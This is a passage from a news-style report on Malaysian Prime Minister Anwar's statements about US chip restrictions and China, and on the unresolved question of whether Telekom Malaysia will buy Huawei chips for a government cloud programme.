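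In the interview published on 24 November, Anwar said that US restrictions would not stop Malaysia from working with Chinese companies. He denied tilting towards China, though he said he generally found Beijing easier to deal with. He also said China had raised no concerns about Malaysia's technology arrangements with Washington. The Straits Times noted that the interview took place before Anwar met Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen that month, so his comments do not cover anything Xi may have said there about the cloud.

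By then the wider US chip restrictions dominated public discussion. Anwar told parliament on 1 December that he had put Malaysia's position on them to Trump in Manila, and to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. On 6 December he said that tens of thousands of workers could be affected and that Malaysia was working with Singapore and other neighbours on a common position. "We are still negotiating," he added, according to Malaysiakini, referring to the restrictions in general rather than to Huawei.

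As of that date, there was no public record of a decision on the programme's chips, a Huawei contract or a cancellation of the evaluation. TM might have placed a small order without announcing it, particularly for a system that will hold intelligence material. A contract for most of the 2 billion ringgit would be much harder to keep secret, because TM is listed on the Malaysian stock exchange and must disclose information likely to affect its share price.
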